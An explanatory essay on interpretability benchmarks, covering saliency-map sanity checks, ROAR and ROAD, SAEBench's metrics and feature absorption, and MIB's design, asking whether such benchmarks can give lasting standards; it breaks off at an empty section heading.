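# Whether interpretability benchmarks can give lasting standards for judging progress in the field

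## What is an interpretability benchmark, and what would make one last?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers call the intermediate numbers its activations. Designers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the rules it ends up following, which come from training.

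An interpretability method is a procedure that produces a claim about how a trained network represents or computes something. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of models, tasks, data and metrics that researchers use to score and compare these methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), "in pursuit of lasting evaluation standards". Whether a benchmark can provide lasting standards depends on what it scores and what reference is available for the scoring.

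### The methods that benchmarks score

Input attribution stays closest to a model's inputs and outputs. It usually produces a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how strongly it influenced the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The model may have responded to something toxic, or only to the mention of a demographic group. A saliency map over the words of the request would offer a first clue as to which.

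A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the activations probably contain the information, but the model may never use it. The probe may also have picked up a different property that correlates with the intended one. For example, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that word frequency correlates with part of speech.

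Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. A single neuron, meaning one number in a vector of activations, often responds to unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers hope the latents will separate these, with one latent for animal names and another for digits.

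Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. The vector can come from an SAE, as when researchers added the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to a model's activations. It can also be the difference between two averages, such as the model's average activations on polite texts and on rude ones.

Activation patching tests whether a model relies on some internal component. For example, a competent model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher also runs the model on a counterfactual input, the same sentence with Mary doing the giving, where the right answer is "John". She then copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and measures how far the answer moves from "Mary" towards "John". The size of that shift is the component's indirect effect.

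A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a whole task. The standard small example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, many models continue with C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) writes a trace of every token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. A head in the next layer matches the final B to that trace and retrieves C. Together, the two kinds of head form the induction circuit.

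The most demanding claims concern causal variables, which are concepts in a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and a method identifies certain dimensions of the activations as holding the carried digit. To test this, the researcher runs the model on 17+25 but replaces the values in those dimensions with the values from a run on 30+47, where nothing carries. If those dimensions do hold the carried digit, the answer changes from 42 to 32 because the one is no longer added to the tens. Neurons may not line up with concepts like this, so a method usually first applies a featurizer, a function that maps the activation vector into a space whose dimensions are meant to match concepts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a function under supervision from the proposed algorithm.

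### The parts of a benchmark

Machine learning adopted benchmarking after AI research had failed to deliver on its promises. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it had funded were making progress. It adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work on a concrete problem with public training data and are scored on data they have not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a modern benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

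An interpretability benchmark keeps this outline but shifts the roles. The trained model, which competes in MNIST, becomes part of the test material.

| Part | Digit recognition (MNIST) | Interpretability benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | A trained model | An interpretability method |
| Models | The competitors themselves | Fixed specimens that every method has to explain |
| Tasks | Name the digit in an image | Behaviours of the models, such as completing the Mary and John sentence |
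| Reference | The true digit for each image | Usually none; an intervention such as patching takes its place |
| Metric | Share of digits correct | Often faithfulness: how closely the explanation's predictions match the model's behaviour when its internals change |
| Baselines | Earlier models | Untransformed neurons, or a circuit picked at random |
| Data splits | Training and evaluation images | Inputs for finding an explanation, for tuning and for scoring, some of them private |
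| Leaderboard | Ranking of models | Ranking of methods |

### Why there is no answer key

The reference row makes the most trouble. On a benchmark like MNIST, the error of a model f over n test items is

error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the correct digit, and ℓ a measure of how far the model's answer lies from the correct one. In an interpretability benchmark f would be the method, xᵢ a model with a behaviour to explain, and yᵢ the true explanation. For an ordinary trained model nobody has yᵢ.

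Researchers have no independent way to write the answer key for an interpretability benchmark, as an examiner can for a mathematics test. The key would have to come from interpretability methods, which are what the benchmark is meant to test. For SAEs, as Mueller and colleagues observe in the 2024 survey, nobody knows the true features beforehand, so developers instead measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Circuits present the same problem. If researchers knew the true circuit, they could compute a method's precision (the share of its proposed components that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's components that it found), but the true circuit in a realistic network is unknown.

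When the correct explanation is unknown, using a sensible guess as a benchmark's answer key is risky. Li and colleagues studied a network trained on the board game Othello and hypothesized that it represented pieces as black or white. Nanda and colleagues later found that it represents them as "mine" or "the opponent's", so the representation flips every turn. If a benchmark had used the original hypothesis as its key, the better account would have scored as wrong.

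There may not be a single correct explanation of how a network works. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes the case of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published a careful account of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a framework that covers the two. Each explanation had experimental support. The survey leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

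Most benchmarks therefore use an intervention instead of an answer key. They change the model's internals as the explanation specifies and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. Passing this test is much better evidence than a plausible story, but more than one explanation can pass. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that compare an explanation with a model's predictions: different explanations can score about equally well and still give inconsistent accounts of the model. It therefore constructs cases where the right explanation is known. *Pando* (2026) does the same with models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree. Constructed cases restore the answer key, but success on them may not carry over to ordinary models.

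### An aim, and the state of the field

MIB is an intervention-based benchmark. Mueller and colleagues write in *MIB* that a benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. They say that what matters is locating mechanisms and concepts precisely and confirming them causally. Researchers who mainly want explanations that people can understand, or warnings of future failures, need not accept that claim. If the field's goals change, a benchmark can lose its authority even though its data and code are still sound.

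A year later, a survey by Barez and colleagues, with more than twenty contributors, still found no widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. They discuss MIB, AxBench (for steering), RAVEL (for isolating attributes such as a city's country) and SAEBench (for SAEs alone), but place all four under causal validity, one of five dimensions they want evaluations to cover. They also describe why results from different papers are hard to combine. Developers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by the change they produce in the output, although all three can be used to steer a model. Authors often report the examples on which their method does well and leave out simple baselines.

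Even the vocabulary changes between surveys. The 2024 survey by Mueller and colleagues lists faithfulness, generalisation, completeness, minimality and interpretability as criteria for circuits. The 2026 survey's dimensions are attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Three of the names recur, but "faithfulness" in 2024 meant how well a circuit captures the full model's behaviour, and in 2026 it means whether the importance scores that a method assigns to components match their measured effects. The older meaning is now closer to "completeness".

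Like MIB, the proposal for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about the reasoning of advanced models, promises a "lasting contribution". It argues that RAVEL, MIB and InterpBench (a set of small models with known circuits) are too controlled to reveal much about frontier systems.

### Six conditions for lasting

No agreed test exists for whether an interpretability benchmark will last. Research on benchmarks in general, together with the missing answer key, suggests a working list of six conditions.

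1. The score measures what it claims to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I: the measurements M(F) on a set of competitors F support a conclusion I only together with extra assumptions A. A benchmark may show that the circuits a method finds reproduce a model's choices on sentences about Mary and John. To conclude that the method finds mechanisms in general, one must also assume that other tasks and models behave alike, and that reproducing a behaviour amounts to explaining it. Benchmark builders often neglect this step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models and machine learning, found that definitions of the thing measured were often missing or contested.

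2. The score repeats. A method's result should survive a new random seed, a small change of settings or a paraphrase of the inputs. For seeds, Barez and colleagues suggest running the method several times, comparing the features or circuits from every pair of runs, and averaging the similarity. A leaderboard that omits such checks can rank noise. The habit of checking is weak across machine learning: according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

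3. The score has headroom, meaning distance between the best current result and the best possible one. The best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, so it can no longer separate good from better. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, with the top systems bunched together. Saturation can be good news. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes the case where systems have truly mastered the task from the case where the test has merely lost its resolution. Interpretability has an extra problem here, since without the true explanation it is hard to say what the best possible score would be. A plateau might be the ceiling, or it might be a limit that all current methods share.

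4. The benchmark admits new kinds of method. SAEBench can score only SAEs, so it has nothing to report about a rival that works differently. The risk is not remote. The 2024 survey argues that better units of analysis than those in use almost certainly await discovery, and it points to concepts that models store in curved or many-dimensional form, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. An entry format that assumes one direction per concept would shut such methods out.

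5. Nobody can raise the score without producing better explanations. Other fields know the failure well. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), which concerns models of atoms and molecules, describes how a benchmark that matters for funding and publication pulls designs towards whatever scores well on it, sometimes at the cost of performance on the problems that matter in practice. In interpretability there is a further shortcut. *Pando* warns that if simply prompting the model reveals the information a test is looking for, a method can appear to read the internals when it has only elicited an answer.

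6. Its keepers can renew it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends periodic refreshes and rotating hidden subsets, and it advises builders to write down the terms for revision or retirement at the design stage, before the top systems become statistically indistinguishable. Protein science shows that long service is possible. The CASP challenge in structure prediction dates from 1994, and the models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize proved themselves on it. CASP can compare predictions with structures that laboratories have measured, a luxury that interpretability lacks.

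These conditions conflict. A benchmark that never changes will eventually run out of headroom or fail to accommodate new methods. But changing it freely makes it a different benchmark, because renewal replaces the items that made old and new scores comparable, and accommodating unfamiliar methods tends to loosen the definition of what the score means.

### A benchmark and a standard

Distinguishing a lasting benchmark from a lasting standard removes part of the tension. A benchmark consists of particular models, tasks and scores, and it eventually becomes outdated. A standard is a criterion for judging methods that researchers can apply again when the models, tasks and methods have all changed. A benchmark is like a thermometer, and a standard is like the temperature scale. A hospital can replace its mercury thermometers with electronic ones and still compare this year's fevers with last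 year's, because both use the same scale.

Interpretability already has some modest standards of this sort. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the original task reflects the probe's own capacity more than anything in the activations. This test doesn't depend on a particular model or dataset, so it applies to this year's language models as well as those of 2019. The same is true of the requirement that a circuit outperform a random set of components of the same size.

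*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies broader criteria. It judges four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility, and explanations from attention patterns fail all three. Criteria this general should stay useful for a long time, but they are imprecise. Five of the twelve verdicts are "maybe", and two careful readers could reach different verdicts. A benchmark gives more precise answers for as long as it works, which is why researchers want both.

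MIB refers to lasting standards in its abstract and describes itself in its conclusion as a "living benchmark" that is not yet in final form. The two statements are compatible if the models and tasks are like thermometers, which can be replaced as long as there is something more permanent to check them against. For temperature, this was originally the freezing and boiling of water, which anyone could reproduce to check a new instrument. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent. The nearest candidates are models with a known mechanism planted in them, since a sound method from any year ought to recover it.

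## Why do benchmarks for a single kind of method go out of date?

Some interpretability benchmarks can score only one family of methods. An early group, from around 2018, tests saliency maps, and a later group, from 2024 on, tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The saliency benchmarks are old enough to show which parts of such a benchmark last. The SAE benchmarks already show some of the same signs of becoming outdated.

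### Randomising the model

Many saliency maps for image classifiers look convincing because they highlight the object in the picture, but a map can do that without depending on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no trained model, yet its output closely resembles that of some saliency methods.

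They proposed two tests. In the weight test, the researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and compares the new map with the old one. The main version randomises the layers one after another, starting with the one nearest the output, until no learned weights remain. In the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labelled "shirt", trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that barely changes in these tests can't be explaining what the model learned. For example, if a network reads CT scans and its maps stay the same when it is trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the maps don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

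The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM computes a coarser map from one of the network's late layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. With several blocks of the network randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map. The maps from before and after randomisation stayed correlated when the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once when the comparison kept the signs.

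Later papers accepted the idea behind the tests but disputed their conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label, and found that both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. A method's result therefore depended partly on the task. One likely reason is that in a picture with a single object, a map of that object looks much the same whichever model it comes from.

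Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the way the tests measure change. A common measure of the similarity between two maps contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where A and B are the same patch of the map before and after randomisation, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, σ_AB is their covariance (how far their bright and dark spots coincide), and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, so the gradient may have passed partly for the wrong reason.

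Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the grass behind a golfer, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. The test can therefore penalise a method for correctly showing no change there. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, reversing the order from 2018. They concluded that the randomisation tests can't rank methods, though they agreed that a good method should be sensitive to the model's weights.

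Researchers still use the weight test as a minimum requirement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer version on a transformer, an architecture absent from the original experiments. This is close to what Adebayo and colleagues wanted, since they presented the tests as checks to run before using a method, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

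### Removing pixels and retraining

A minimum requirement doesn't show which of two methods that meet it is better. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) set out to rank saliency methods using ROAR ("remove and retrain").

An obvious way to test whether a method finds the pixels a model relies on is to delete those pixels and see whether the model's accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because the model has never seen pictures with most of their content missing. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by deleting 90% of the pixels at random from photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than lost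 information.

ROAR therefore trains new networks on damaged images. The researcher uses the method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images. The further the network's accuracy falls on the damaged test images, the better the method has done. A method should at least beat two controls, a random ranking of pixels and a ranking by a standard edge filter.

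Hooker and colleagues tested eighteen methods and variants on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from fifteen noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but they noticed that these two tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods scattered their deletions over the picture.

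These results favor different methods from the sanity checks. The gradient passed the weight test but did worse than chance under ROAR. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the best methods under ROAR were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight test. Someone choosing a saliency method in 2019 would have chosen differently depending on which paper they trusted.

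The later criticism of ROAR concerns the shape of the deleted area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency method selects the object for deletion, but deleting it leaves a hole on the same side, and the retrained network can infer the answer from the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad score. To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a network on only the outlines of the deleted areas. It classified small photographs with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

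The leak also made rankings unstable. Deleting the least important pixels first should produce the same ranking of methods as deleting the most important first, once the scoring is reversed. Rong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between the two rankings, and one version of SmoothGrad came last in one order and first in the other. Their replacement, ROAD, fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deletion hard to detect. With ROAD, the correlation rose to 0.61, retraining became unnecessary, and the time to evaluate one method fell from 3,903 seconds to 33. The computation needed for retraining had already limited ROAR's use. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it only on a collection of small images for that reason.

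The same 2021 paper reported in passing that smoothing a saliency map brought its ROAR score level with those of the leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) developed this into a systematic objection. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map, so if blurring improves the score, the score is measuring something other than that information. In 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and levels of deletion, a standard blur improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times.

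Deleting one compact block removes more information from a picture than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, which a network can often infer from their neighbours. On another collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues deleted half of each picture at random. The retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither choice carries any information about the original model, but ROAR would rank the rectangle far ahead. This effect may explain part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to delete whole objects.

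Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to prove that a saliency map can get the best possible ROAR score while containing no information about the model. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the correct label equals the first pixel. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixel the model uses, and ROAR deletes the highlighted pixel. A fixed map that always highlights the first pixel, whatever the model does, gets this score because ROAR always deletes the pixel that determines the label.

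Researchers kept using ROAR after its ranking of methods went out of date, and Song and colleagues list adopters up to 2025. Its most durable part is probably the comparison with a random ranking and an edge filter. On Birdsnap, with 90% of pixels deleted, the best and worst of the three basic methods were only 4.22 percentage points apart. A leaderboard without these controls would have put one of the three first without showing that they all did worse than the random ranking.

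### How SAEs came to be scored on sparsity and reconstruction

Developers of SAEs had a convenient measure from the start, because the training procedure supplies one. The basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set it out, takes an activation vector x from a language model and computes

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D·h + b_D

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a list h of strengths, one for each latent, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that remain active. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

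loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|hᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Without a penalty, the SAE could spread every concept over thousands of latents, but too large a penalty would make it use very few latents and reconstruct the activations badly.

Each value of λ thus gives one compromise, and several values trace a curve. One axis of the curve is usually L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The other can be the reconstruction error, or a score called loss recovered:

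loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the language model's normal error at predicting the next word, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.8 and 11.0, the SAE has recovered (3.8 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.9 of what the activations contributed.

The curve became the standard measure because it needs no labels for a model's features. Anyone can compute it for any SAE, and a new design that reconstructs better at the same sparsity looks like clear progress. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this measure guided most of the improvements to SAEs, while results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary. They also describe a case where the measure fails completely. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate latent for every activation, which would give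 perfect reconstruction with one active latent per input without explaining anything.

### Feature absorption

A more realistic failure arises in ordinary SAEs whenever one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described it and named it feature absorption. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) illustrated it with the word "short" in the online post that introduced SAEBench. Suppose an SAE has learned one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both activate whenever "short" appears, but the second already implies the first, so the SAE can activate one fewer latent by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word.

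In a simplified case, suppose the two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. Two separate latents each need strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs strength √2 to rebuild the same vector, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The single latent gives the same reconstruction with a lower loss and one fewer active latent, so the SAE scores better on the yardstick.

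But the explanation is now wrong. A researcher who sees the latent fire on many words beginning with S will label it "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on "short". In practice, the gaps are hard to predict. Such a latent might miss an arbitrary 5% of words beginning with S because other latents have absorbed the feature for those words. If the concept were more serious, such as a sign of deception, anyone relying on the latent would miss those cases without warning.

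### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) responds to this problem by adding other measures to the old one. Its eight metrics cover reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and feature disentanglement (whether independent concepts have separate latents).

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, at a given sparsity |
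| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent, written by a language model, predicts which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent, or a handful, can identify a known concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How far other latents take over from the main latents for a word's first letter |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one attribute of a city or person and leaves the others alone |
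| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares unrelated knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents frees a classifier from a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms the probe for that class and no other |

The last two are new. For SCR, the researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it picks up gender as well as profession. She then deletes the SAE latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

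SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy before the deletion, A_abl the accuracy after it, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 60%, 80% and 90%, the deletion has closed two thirds of the gap. A high score suggests that a small group of latents held gender and little else.

TPP extends the idea to texts with several classes and no misleading cue. The researcher trains one probe for each profession and deletes the latents most relevant to, say, dentists. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the other classes. It is high when the dentist probe loses accuracy and the attorney probe doesn't.

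### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used seven architectures: ReLU (the basic design), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. They trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, but varied the sparsity and the dictionary size (about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents).

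The most striking result came from the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activations by itself. A small dictionary has too few latents to include one for "short", so training more strongly favors keeping a complete "starts with S" latent. On the old measure, with fewer than 100 latents active, Matryoshka came fifth of the seven architectures and BatchTopK came first. But in the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It led by around 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR.

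Several other SAE designs had been promoted for better reconstruction, but Karvonen and colleagues report in the online post that they were often hard to tell apart on the remaining metrics. The ranking of some pairs depended on the metric. Gated SAEs, for example, recovered more loss than P-anneal SAEs but showed more absorption. A researcher judging by reconstruction would have seen steady progress through several generations of SAE and might have dismissed Matryoshka SAEs as a small step back.

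Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most architectures they made absorption worse and lowered the SCR score. Matryoshka was the exception, since absorption rose only slightly with dictionary size and SCR generally improved. No sparsity level was best on every metric, although 50 to 150 active latents was a reasonable compromise.

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts like professions and demographics too weakly to test how well SAEs separate them. They therefore based their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. That was sensible for a 2025 benchmark, but the ranking of SAE designs depends on the model they are trained on, so it may not hold for models much larger than Gemma-2-2B.

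At least one finding reversed within months. The first version of SAEBench, in December 2024, showed relatively little absorption in ReLU SAEs. After the team improved its training procedure for them, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team attributes the earlier result to the many dead latents in those SAEs, which never fired and so lowered the absorption score.

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into a single score. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and people use SAEs for different purposes, so any weighting would be arbitrary. As a result, the benchmark can't show which SAE is best overall, and a developer can usually find some metric on which a new design leads.

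They also acknowledge that baselines other than SAEs beat SAEs on several of the tasks. They keep these tasks for coverage, and some, such as sparse probing, serve mainly as diagnostics. SAEs win other comparisons. For example, their latents are easier to describe in words than a model's individual neurons, and a single latent identifies concepts better than a single number taken from the raw activations. But that last comparison puts the raw activations at a disadvantage, because an ordinary probe can use all of them at once.

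### Three causes of ageing

The two generations of tests suggest three reasons why a benchmark for one kind of method goes out of date, and each needs a different fix.

Researchers can lose interest in a whole family of methods, and then fewer people need the results of a benchmark built for it. ROAR can still rank saliency maps for image classifiers, which some computer vision researchers still want. But newer benchmarks such as MIB and SAEBench concern the internals of language models, where ranking pixels is not useful. SAEBench could go out of date in the same way, as some laboratories have turned away from SAEs. Better metrics can't prevent this, because the cause lies outside the benchmark.

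A metric can also require methods to take a particular form. ROAR needs a ranking of input features, which a circuit doesn't provide. Most SAEBench metrics need latents, and several also need a decoder. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had to adapt one baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), an old statistical technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. They treated each direction as a latent and built an encoder and a decoder from the directions. The result reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly all its latents are active at once, so it falls at an extreme of the sparsity curve where no SAE competes with it.

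Newer methods fit the benchmark to different degrees. Karvonen and colleagues did not score the three methods discussed below, so we have to judge their fit from what each metric requires.

Transcoders are the method most similar to SAEs. They also have an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, but researchers train them to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, so they should work on transcoders unchanged. Loss recovered would work if the transcoder's prediction replaced the layer's output. Absorption, SCR and TPP compare latents with probes trained on the activations that the SAE reconstructs, so a transcoder would need new probes on the layer's output, and its scores would then not be strictly comparable with SAE scores.

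None of the eight metrics applies unchanged to an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An oracle has no latents to count, delete or describe, and it doesn't reconstruct activations. One could ask it the questions behind the sparse probing task, such as whether a review is positive, but the task's central restriction to one latent would be meaningless.

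The Jacobian lens uses a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in an activation would alter the model's later computations. SAEBench can't evaluate it either unless someone first converts its readings into a set of latents with a decoder, as Karvonen and colleagues did for PCA. Even then, its sparsity would depend on the cut-off that person chose.

The 2018 weight test was designed to check saliency maps, but it is easier to apply to other kinds of method because it requires only outputs and a way to compare them. Following work by Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare SAEs trained on a language model with random weights against SAEs trained on the finished model. The SAEs from the finished model scored much better on most metrics, but only slightly better on automated interpretability and worse on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues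 warn against reading much into the TPP result, since probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with and the metric was designed for comparisons within one model. Still, the test raised questions about SAE metrics, and a 2026 audit of SAEBench has since examined how far its scores exceed chance.

The remaining cause is the lack of outside baselines. When a benchmark compares SAEs only with other SAEs, each new design can beat the last while all of them perform worse than a simple probe. These improvements are real, but they may not be progress for interpretability, because a researcher with a practical task would do better to use the probe. Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and an edge filter in ROAR, which is how they discovered that popular methods were worse than guessing. SAEBench partly avoids this problem by showing a PCA baseline in its charts and, for RAVEL,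 a supervised upper reference based on distributed alignment search, which scored 0.87. But its headline results compare one SAE architecture with another, and a reader who looks only at those could easily miss how SAEs compare with other methods.

Missing outside baselines are the easiest of the three problems to fix, since a benchmark's maintainers can add them at any time. A metric that assumes a method takes a certain form has to be redesigned, usually so that it depends less on how the method works and more on what someone can do with its output.

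### Why build them anyway?

These benchmarks are also useful because they depend on one kind of method. Absorption is a fault in how a dictionary divides concepts among its latents, so a test has to look at latents to detect it. If a general benchmark measured how well every method finds words beginning with S, and an SAE scored 95% where a probe scored 100%, we would know that the SAE was worse, but not why. The missing 5% could be due to noise, too small a dictionary, or too little training. SAEBench compares the main latents with a probe and then looks for other latents that make up the difference, so it can attribute the loss to absorption, which developers can then try to repair. The results for Matryoshka suggest that such repairs are possible.

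Dead latents also hardly affect a comparison between an SAE and a steering vector, but they misled the SAEBench team about absorption until someone looked for them. Comparing different methods can show that one performs worse, but finding the specific fault takes tests designed for that kind of method. SAEBench is also useful for practical questions specific to SAEs, such as how long to train them. On many of its metrics, SAEs reached most of their final score after a tenth of the full training run.

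Metrics that rely on labelled concepts can examine only the small share of latents that correspond to something people have labelled, such as first letters, professions or product categories. An SAE could do well on these and badly on the concepts that safety researchers care about most. Even a precise diagnosis of SAEs' faults can't establish that SAEs are worth improving. That requires comparing them with probes, steering vectors and supervised methods on the same task, using a score that also works for methods without latents.

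## How can one benchmark compare different kinds of method?

SAEBench can test latents because all the methods it compares have them. A benchmark open to several kinds of method has to test something else that they all produce. For MIB, which Mueller and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, entrants submit either a ranking of a model's connections by importance or the location of a given concept in the model's activations. MIB then changes the activations accordingly and scores how the model's answers change. Methods can use gradients, a second network or trial and error to produce the submission.

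MIB has separate tracks for circuit localisation, which is for methods that find circuits, and causal variable localisation, which is for methods that find concepts. Each track has its own scores, so MIB never ranks one kind of method against the other.

### Tasks, models and data

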